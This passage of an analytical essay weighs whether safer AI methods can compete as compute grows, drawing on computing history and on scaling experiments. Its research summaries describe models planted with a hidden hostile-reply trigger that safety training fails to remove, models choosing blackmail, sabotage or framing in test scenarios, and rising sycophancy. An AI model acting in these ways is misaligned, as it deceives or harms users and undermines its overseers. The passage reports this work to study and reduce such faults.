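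Algorithms also improved over those decades, so a comparison like this may credit compute with some of their contribution. Compute still mattered. IBM engineers planning Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess algorithm would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to do that three years later. So desktop computers were already fast enough to run a world-class chess program, but people lacked the algorithm, and finding it probably took a lot of computer time.

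The bitter lesson is a serious warning about safer methods that depend on hand-written rules or on forcing a system to reason as people do. It is much less relevant to a choice between two general methods that both learn from data. The safer of the two could also benefit from more compute, and its prospects would again depend on how its scaling compares with the other's.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models, today's leading method. He calls it an open question whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of compute but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. Patel suggests that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience, and the success of reinforcement learning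 applied to them since late 2024 fits that suggestion well. But if Sutton and admirers of the bitter lesson disagree about which method it favours, a funder can't use it to rule out alternatives in advance.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to leap ahead of the Western computer industry. An institute called ICOT ran it. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as computers whose basic operation would be logical inference from stored knowledge. ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

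A logic program is easier to inspect than a neural network because people can read its rules. Japan didn't choose logic programming for safety reasons, but the project is one of the closest historical examples of a government backing what would now count as a safer method. It also alarmed the United States, where the Defense Department began its own programme, which eventually cost about $1 billion.

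The Japanese project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, counts 500 more people working on it at outside companies in the 1991 financial year.

Much of the technology worked. ICOT and its partners built parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and a theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. An improved version of the program later settled some open problems in algebra.

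But the project's main software ran only on the project's own machines, which Uchida calls an obvious obstacle to spreading it. By the early 1990s, other companies were selling general-purpose parallel computers. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project, mostly to rewrite the software for ordinary machines. The rewritten system ran at 2 million logical inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description of the specialised machines, puts the speed of each of their processors at 300,000–600,000 steps a second. The units differ slightly, but the commercial workstations were apparently 3 to 12 times as fast as a processor designed for the job. The largest specialised machine had 512 processors and a combined speed of about 250 million steps a second, nominally equal to roughly 70 of the DEC computers.

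A committee MITI set up to assess the project praised its academic value but judged the results too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. An outside assessor wrote in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that several of the interesting results could have come from more standard hardware and software. A *New York Times* story from June 1992, reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the government was giving the software away, even to foreigners. The path had seemed wise in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in another direction, and Japan's willingness to persist with a long-term plan had become a disadvantage.

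The specialised machines lost to ordinary computers, which had also become faster at running logic programs. Cheap compute removed the reason for buying the special hardware, and the software then failed to find enough customers. Neural networks took another two decades to become dominant, so the dates don't fit the bitter lesson's explanation, that readable logic lost to neural networks that used more compute. The case is strong evidence against funding hardware that only one method can use, but weaker evidence that a method will lose because its rival uses more compute.

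### Lisp machines

American companies made a similar bet on computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. The best known was Symbolics, which grew out of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1980. Fifteen researchers there had been sharing one computer, so a powerful machine for each programmer was attractive. According to Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics*, the company produced four generations of hardware before going bankrupt in 1996, partly because of internal disputes and poor business decisions. Hackaday's *The Lambda Papers* (2025) attributes the disappearance of Lisp machines in general to lost AI research funding and faster commodity hardware.

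The programmer Paul Graham, in a comment reproduced by Lemonodor (2007), recalled that Lisp on Sun workstations became as fast as Lisp on a Symbolics machine, but that he switched mainly because he found the Lisp machines needlessly complicated. A former Symbolics employee quoted on the same page says that the company was slow to admit that its advantage was disappearing, and that colleagues regarded anyone who raised the subject as an outsider. People developing a safer AI method could be similarly reluctant to admit that it is falling behind, so its funders should have someone else compare it with the leading method.

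Sun could spread the cost of developing each new workstation over sales to engineers, banks and universities, while Symbolics had to recover its costs mostly from AI programmers. Symbolics therefore did not benefit from much of the shared improvement (S in the earlier cost formula) that was making everyone else's computing cheaper. A safer AI method that needs its own chips would face the same disadvantage, and its rivals' chips now have a far larger market than Sun's workstations did.

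### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks once lost out in this way. By 1989 researchers had most of the algorithms they needed for deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers. They had also combined backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters, with a design suited to images. It still took decades for most of the field to accept that this was a promising direction.

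In Hooker's account, neural networks mainly lacked a suitable chip. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip designed for this can do many of the multiplications at once. Ordinary processors handled instructions more or less in sequence and lost time moving data to and from memory. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost.

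Graphics chips solved the problem, though manufacturers had developed them for video games and animation, which also require many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began using the chips to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

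This complicates the claim that compute decides. Which calculations become cheap depends on which chips people buy, and for years most buyers of graphics chips were gamers. Their demand helped develop the chips later used for neural networks, roughly as demand from satellites helped develop solar cells.

It is harder to say how much was luck. Films and scientific simulations also need parallel calculation, so someone might well have developed similar chips without video games. Neural networks might still have taken over without the accident, but at a different time. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

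The same process may now protect the leading design. When Hooker was writing, a new generation of chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made economic sense only if its intended use would last more than three years. Designers therefore optimised chips for models that already had customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware tuned for Transformers could also lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of producing it one word at a time.

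A safer method could therefore be expensive even if it needs no extra calculations. If current chips perform its calculations at a fifth of the usual speed, its developer pays as much as if it needed five times as many. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. That is reasonable for a university group with time to spare, but a funder who wants developers to adopt a safer method soon would do better to choose one that runs well on the chips those developers already own.

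### Memory-safe languages and post-quantum cryptography

Two cases from computer security are more encouraging. Programs written in the languages C and C++ can read or overwrite memory that they shouldn't, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take control of computers. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Older ones such as Java usually made programs slower, because they managed memory while the program ran. Rust, which the browser maker Mozilla began sponsoring in 2009, does most of the checking before the program runs. Rust programs are about as fast as C++ programs, so research in effect removed most of the safety tax.

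Google has written much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. It reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. It also reported that engineers spent about a quarter less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to undo them about a quarter as often. Google was assessing its own work, and the two languages may have attracted different kinds of tasks, but the safer method appears to have become the more efficient one. Google could also introduce Rust one component at a time, like an add-on technique, without replacing all the old code.

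Post-quantum cryptography depended more on public action. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer that could do this. Few customers would have paid for this protection on their own. NIST's slow public process also gave researchers time to find flaws in the proposals. In 2022 researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

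Neither case involved a rival that could win by using more compute. People could also test whether an option was safer. They could check whether a language ruled out a class of memory errors, and cryptographers could attack a proposed code for years before anyone relied on it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI method will remain safe in a much more capable system, so an AI standards body would find it harder to choose well.

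### Replies to the determinists

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers Barnett and colleagues point by point. He agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones but thinks people can choose what to work on next. For example, tools for attacking computers need not, in principle, come before tools for defending them. Drago also has a commercial interest in the question, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users.

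Drago's best historical example is the wheel. Mesoamerican societies put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but only loaded goods onto their backs. The example is a problem for the claim that societies always arrive at the same solutions, but it is less informative about AI. No neighbouring empire was gaining an advantage from wheeled carts, whereas an AI company that ignores a better method will soon have a competitor that uses it.

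He also cites renewable energy, the Apollo programme and the AI industry. Apollo gave integrated circuits an early market. Drago argues that AI advanced faster because Google published its work on the Transformer, donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT though few of its staff expected it to succeed. He estimates that these choices brought general AI decades closer, partly because experts' forecasts have shortened so much since 2020. But forecasts also shorten when earlier ones were too pessimistic. Also, these choices accelerated a method that was about to benefit from a great deal of new compute, and it would be harder to persuade developers to adopt a method that benefits less.

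Drago proposes AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Workers would want such tools to stay employed, and heavy use might make the tools cheaper, as happened with solar panels. He thinks this has to start soon, while those workers still have wages to spend. But an assistant and an automated replacement can use the same underlying model, in which case money spent on the assistant would also improve the replacement. Drago's case also relied partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have since become much more capable.

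Other critics object that history depends on small events. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. One person's decision can matter enormously, but Petrov's concerned the use of a technology that both sides had already built. The critics also point to movable type, which Chinese printers invented centuries before Gutenberg but which had much less effect in China because Chinese writing needs thousands of characters. A technology's setting clearly matters, but nobody chose the Chinese script to slow down printing, so the example is at least as much evidence that circumstances constrain people as that people can steer technology.

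### Changing the order or the destination

Most of these examples changed when a technology arrived, and only some of them changed what people eventually used:

| Case | What changed |
|---|---|
| Wheeled transport in Mesoamerica | The order: carts came with the Spanish, centuries later than they could have |
| Apollo and integrated circuits | The order: public money created an early market for a technology with many other uses |
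| The AI industry | The order, by an unknown number of years |
| Renewable energy | The order, and perhaps the destination if fossil fuels never recover their share |
| Memory-safe languages | The destination for much new software, though a great deal of old code remains |
| Post-quantum cryptography | The order: a defence became available before the attack |

Barnett and colleagues can therefore accept nearly all of Drago's examples, since they already allow that people can delay a technology. But this concession matters more than they acknowledge, because Bostrom's strategy requires only changing the order in which technologies are developed.

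*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely accepts technological determinism, makes a similar point using the end of the British Empire as an example. Britain was probably going to lose its colonies whatever anyone did. Yet Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is enough for post-quantum cryptography, provided that people adopt the new codes well before the first capable quantum computer. They have to adopt them early because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists. Changing the order could also be enough for an add-on technique that has to be ready before a dangerous capability appears.

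A temporary delay isn't enough for a safer method that is meant to replace the leading one. In the earlier example, a constant threefold penalty left the safer method about eight months behind. A rule that delayed only the riskier method by eight months would let both reach the same capability at the same time. But the safer method would still need three times as much compute, so developers would have little reason to stay with it once the rule ended. The delay would have a lasting benefit only if people used the time to reduce the penalty, agree on permanent rules or make the riskier method safer.

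### Whether any case could refute the claim

The broad version of Barnett and colleagues' claim is easy to test, although Drago accuses them of holding a position that no evidence could disprove. The evidence counts against the claim, because societies haven't developed the same technologies in the same order. The wheel is one example.

The narrower claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Barnett and colleagues use this condition to explain two apparent exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them. They argue that human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is little evidence against the claim.

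Both explanations are plausible, but it is too easy to produce more like them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others could build them. A determinist could say that an alliance with a nuclear power is an adequate substitute, or that the remaining countries will build them eventually. A determinist could explain the hardware lottery in a similar way. Neural networks spent decades on the margins after researchers had the main algorithms, which seems to contradict the idea that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. But the determinist can always add graphics chips to the list of prerequisites afterwards.

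A fair test would require determinists to make predictions in advance. They could list technologies that don't yet exist, have independent experts rate the advantage each would bring, and set a date by which somebody should have built the highly rated ones. If governments were still holding back several of those at the deadline, that would be strong evidence against the determinists' claim. Drago's position that we can steer technology needs a similar test. It is hard to refute if every success counts in its favour and people can dismiss each failure, such as the Fifth Generation project, as a badly chosen target.

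The exception for nuclear power also has an implication that Barnett and colleagues don't draw. They write that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well and cost nearly as little. If so, research that makes a safer AI method almost as good as the riskier one could also make it possible to restrict the riskier one. The safer method wouldn't have to win on price alone, but it would have to be close enough that a government could impose the restriction without giving up most of what AI can do.

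## Experiments on what safer AI methods cost as models grow

Many researchers have compared a safer method with a competing method at a single model size, but far fewer have measured how the gap changes as models grow.

### Early results on human feedback

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the early work on turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Askell and colleagues (2021) tried a light method, a written prompt that encouraged the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Large models generally lost little ability, but on one test, predicting the last word of a passage, the drop in ability didn't depend on model size.

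Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss that became known as the "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RLHF training greatly reduced the loss. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

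So RLHF seemed to reduce models' abilities less as they grew, and eventually to improve them. But these studies measured the ability a model lost without holding its level of safety fixed. Later work has found that some faults get worse as models grow. According to Canale's review, larger models are more sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear, and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. On the other hand, testers found it harder to provoke larger RLHF models into harmful answers, so a single rate of lost ability can't describe all these effects.

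### The effort of correcting a fault

Canale asks how much effort it takes to push one particular fault below a fixed level, and treats the answer as a scaling law:

effort = a × N^α

Here N is the model's number of parameters and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model.

Canale's first test reused data from an experiment in which other researchers trained classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam, to resist deliberately misleading input. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to cut the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, so the defence's share of that compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as the models grew. Classifiers trained against a weaker kind of attack did not reach the 10% target at any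 size, so the exponent is specific to the training method as well as to the flaw it corrects.

Canale then corrected faults in Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each correction added a small set of new parameters and left the original ones unchanged. A correction counted only if the model's score on a broad knowledge test stayed within two points of its original score.

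| Fault | How often the uncorrected models showed it, smallest to largest | α for compute, all sizes | α for compute, 7 billion parameters and up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing false answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 37–48%, little change | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.93 |

As the models became about 150 times larger, the compute needed to correct false answers barely changed, while the compute needed rose roughly 11-fold for risky aims and about 60-fold for sycophancy. The 95% interval for sycophancy's α, from 0.62 to 1.05, includes the possibility that compute grows in proportion to model size. However, a common fault wasn't necessarily hard to fix. The 72-billion-parameter model was among the most sycophantic, yet 128 to 256 training examples were enough to correct it in two of three runs.

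Most of the advantage comes from the smaller models, as the last column shows. Canale proves that this will happen if a fault combines several problems whose costs grow at different rates. Suppose one part of the work costs 90 units at every model size, while another starts at 10 units and doubles in cost each time the model doubles in size. The first doubling raises the total cost by 10%, but the sixth raises it by 78%. An exponent fitted to small models therefore underestimates how fast costs grow in larger ones. Larger models also started closer to the target for false answers. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57.

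Even an exponent of 1, meaning that the correction grows in proportion to the number of parameters, might be practical. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so the correction takes a shrinking share of training compute as models grow.

A bigger problem is knowing what to correct. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes, which made them give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared. Safety training removed the behaviour at every size with 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The safety training could counteract but not change the separate parameters that held the behaviour, so a fault learned in the usual way might be easier to remove.

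### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering changes what a model learns from before training begins and leaves its architecture unchanged. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They compared these with an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. About 92% of documents passed a keyword filter and needed no further checks, and in one version a small classifier screened some of the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that much extra compute is equivalent to a delay of about two days.

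O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. The models withstood attempts to teach them the missing subject with 300 million tokens of text, and resisted such training over ten times better than earlier safeguards did. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. No defence in the study stopped an attacker who retrained the model and also gave it the relevant documents. This weakness matters more now that AI agents can search the web. The ability to use supplied information could also help a developer keep some customers, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a company could let trusted users' models consult a restricted library.

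That experiment used only one size of model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

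These factors measure how much medical ability the model lost, so a larger number means better protection. Both grew with model size, which means filtering worsened the scaling exponent for medicine. The largest token-filtered model was also slightly worse at biology, but Rathi and Radford saw no effect on its answers in more distant subjects.

Filtering should also take a smaller share of training compute as models grow. Screening a token takes the same compute regardless of model size, while training on that token takes more in a larger model. This assumes that the same filter remains good enough. A large model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, and screening them out could require a filter that uses more compute. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor filter could work well in models trained with enough compute if it erred toward removing too much, but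 then the model also loses more harmless text. Dangerous biology may also overlap with research that customers will pay for.

Filtering suits knowledge that appears in recognisable passages. A willingness to deceive would be much harder to filter out because it is not tied to a particular subject.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers can also add text that encourages good behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic documents into a model's ordinary training data, which had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper counts complexity as part of the safety tax, because developers are more likely to use a technique that fits their existing training process.

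*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested several kinds of added training text on older Claude models, using fictional situations where the model could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 30 million tokens of similar situations in which the model behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of these examples it fell to about 1%.

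Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer than before. It also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its conduct, which training on situations resembling the test had not done. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

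Three million tokens is a negligible amount of training, since even the modest models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion. But the main tests measured behaviour, so they show how little text the method needs, not whether it reduces capability. Kutasov and colleagues also have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, although Anthropic has used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. In one experiment on a smaller class of model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived a later round of reinforcement learning. That round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly easy test. A round that rewarded only success at difficult tasks might reduce the benefits.

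### Weight-sparse transformers

Other researchers have changed the model itself to make it easier to understand. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost all the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) are nonzero. Each behaviour depends on many connections, which also contribute to many other behaviours. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to separate these overlapping connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

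Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping performance above a set standard. The part that remained, the "circuit" for that task, was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same overall error.

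The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a third copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks lists inside other lists by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the signal, and confirmed that it made the model fail. Very long lists also made dense models of similar ability fail. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, rather than just found a plausible description of it.

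A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the extra training compute alone amounts to a delay of about 2.9 to 4.3 years. Customers would also pay more for every answer because the model takes more compute to run.

It is unclear whether the penalty changes with scale. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But wider models also take more compute to train, so this doesn't show that the penalty is shrinking. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the size limit and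 the high compute requirement both remain.

Better software and training techniques could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues doubt that networks with scattered zeros will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect to train interpretable frontier models this way. Current AI chips save little work when the zeros are scattered, so Hooker's hardware lottery probably contributes to the inefficiency.

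Weight sparsity therefore takes far too much compute to replace today's leading method, but it might work better as an add-on. Gao and colleagues also trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they altered a feature in a sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model's output moved in the expected direction. They suggest using this technique to study a narrow but important subject, such as deception, without having to explain a whole frontier model.

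Sparse models may also help develop other methods. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand many of the remaining weights individually, which is far less common in dense models.

### A language model built around concepts

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger interpretable model with a less drastic change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Before the model outputs a word, a layer breaks its internal state into labelled concepts, other concepts that it learned without labels, and a remainder. There are more than 33,000 labelled concepts, such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. Each part adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible word, so a user can see how much a concept contributed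 and strengthen or weaken its effect.

Madsen and colleagues trained two transformer designs, each with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. One was a standard language model, and the other, like Steerling-8B, used text diffusion. They report that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. Their four measures of interpretability all improved as compute increased.

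This is the most encouraging result so far for a change to the architecture, but the trend is uncertain. In the standard design, error fell as C^−0.060 without the concept layer and as C^−0.070 with it. If these trends held, the interpretable version would eventually overtake the other, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so the smallest interpretable models do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look too steep. If that explanation is right, the small models don't reliably predict how the penalty changes at larger sizes.

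A small increase in error can also represent a large compute penalty. With an exponent of 0.06, closing a 5% gap in error takes more than twice as much compute. Madsen and colleagues used their small models to predict an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual error was 2.72, about 4% higher, which is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute. The forecast is respectable for a much larger model, but too imprecise to settle whether the penalty stays fixed.

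For the full-sized model, Guide Labs relies on comparisons with other developers' models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B averaged 48.2% and 49.3% with about twice the compute. But Steerling-8B's lead comes from two mathematics tests, and its later training included extra mathematics and code. On the other five tests, it averaged about 62%, while Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B each averaged about 64%. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model with about twice the compute, averaged 61.8% on all seven. Differences in training data could explain much of this, so the comparison is little help in measuring how much the concept layer reduces performance.

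A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* also questions how much the layer explains, warning that training a model to display labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern because the concepts feed directly into the final scores, and the concept layer accounts for about 88% of the scores' total size. However, that figure includes unlabelled concepts the model found itself, and the transformer that produces the internal state remains as hard to understand as any other. An auditor could learn that the concept of state elections made a word more likely without learning why that concept was active.

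Weight sparsity explains much simpler behaviour, but in much more depth, so the difference between the two penalties partly reflects how much understanding each method provides.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads work at the non-profit LawZero on a more radical replacement called Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for it. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that the risk is limited under stated assumptions and discusses what a concrete design would require. It gives no compute penalty to compare with those of trained models.

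### Safety that arrives with scale

Some safety properties may need no special method because they improve as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety tests followed general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models. Scores on many of these tests correlated strongly with capability.

A safety test whose scores closely track general capabilities is a poor way to judge a safer method. A developer could train a larger model, get a better safety score and announce progress, even if its safety research had contributed nothing. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The property being tested may still be valuable, but funders who want to change the order of development should give priority to properties that won't improve with scale anyway. A low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a safety test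 is useful, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Canale's uncorrected Qwen models gave fewer false answers as they got larger. Money spent on reducing risky aims or sycophancy is therefore more likely than money spent on reducing false answers to achieve something that growth in compute would not.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a newer study of AI agents, found a weaker connection. The correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 in its original 21 models but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40, though the difference between the original and added models could be due to chance. In the larger group, capability had a correlation of 0.34 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close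 to zero. Some models from different organisations had similar capability scores but different safety scores. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but doesn't show what developers gave up to make the safer choices.

### The missing exponents

The experiments used different definitions of cost, so their numbers don't form a ranking:

| Method | Sizes tested | Baseline | Measured cost | Trend with scale |
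|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Up to 52 billion parameters | The same models before RLHF | Lower scores below about 10 billion parameters, higher scores at 13 and 52 billion | Shrank, then became a benefit |
| Adversarial training, Canale | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | Each classifier's pretraining compute | 0.3% of that compute, falling to 0.03% | Shrinks as a share |
| Correcting visible faults, Canale | 0.5 to 72 billion | The same models, uncorrected | Compute growing as N^−0.05 to N^0.83 | Depends on the fault, and less favourable in larger models |
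| Document filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | The same design, unfiltered data | 0.83% of training compute | Not tested |
| Token filtering, Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | The same designs, unfiltered data | Slightly weaker biology | Protection grows, but the trend in cost is unclear |
| Teaching reasons, Kutasov and colleagues | Two classes of Claude model | The same models without the added text | 3 million tokens for the most efficient dataset | Not tested systematically |
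| Concept layer, Madsen and colleagues | Small matched models, and one with 8 billion | The same designs without the layer | Higher error, and 4% of parameters at 8 billion | Reported as fixed, but uncertain |
| Weight sparsity, Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Dense models of similar capability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Unknown |

The add-on techniques have mostly needed little extra compute, but that helps only if they also catch faults that developers don't know about. For the two changes to the architecture, the exponent is either unknown or unreliable.

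Researchers have tested few safer methods at enough model sizes to estimate a scaling exponent. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level changes with model size. Most related comparisons used only two to five sizes, and many stopped at 70 billion parameters.

A better experiment would use the same data for both methods and tune their settings equally carefully. It would also need precise measurements. Canale calculates that a team testing seven model sizes across a hundredfold range must measure the cost at each size to within about 16% to know the exponent relating cost to scale to within 0.1. Even an error of 0.1 would make the predicted cost wrong by a factor of two after a thousandfold increase in scale.

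## How AI companies have responded to scarcity, demand and rules

Experiments can measure the drawbacks of a safer method, but whether a company adopts it also depends on which chips the company can buy, what its customers want and what its rivals do. The AI industry's recent history provides some evidence about these influences, but several things usually changed at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each.

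### Chip export controls and Chinese efficiency research

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift because the rules targeted the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI. The government added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers didn't choose this scarcity, so their response is a rough test of induced innovation. If Hicks's idea applies to AI, they should have started looking for ways to do more with fewer or weaker chips.

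DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appears to have done so. It trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first set of rules. V3 came out in December 2024 and performed about as well as the leading American models of the time that lacked a reasoning stage. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

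Several techniques kept the cost down. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text it has already processed, and it does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster.

DeepSeek also worked on communication between chips. The H800 could calculate about as fast as the H100 that Nvidia sold elsewhere, but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers limited the number of machines each token could be sent to, and scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while data was in transit. This is the best evidence that the controls changed the direction of research, because the engineers were economising on the bandwidth that the rules had made scarce.

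DeepSeek's other techniques are weaker evidence, because it might have adopted them even without export controls. Anyone who pays for chips has a reason to use them efficiently. Google had trained very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and the French company Mistral, which faced no export controls, released a popular one in 2023. American researchers were also working on less precise arithmetic.

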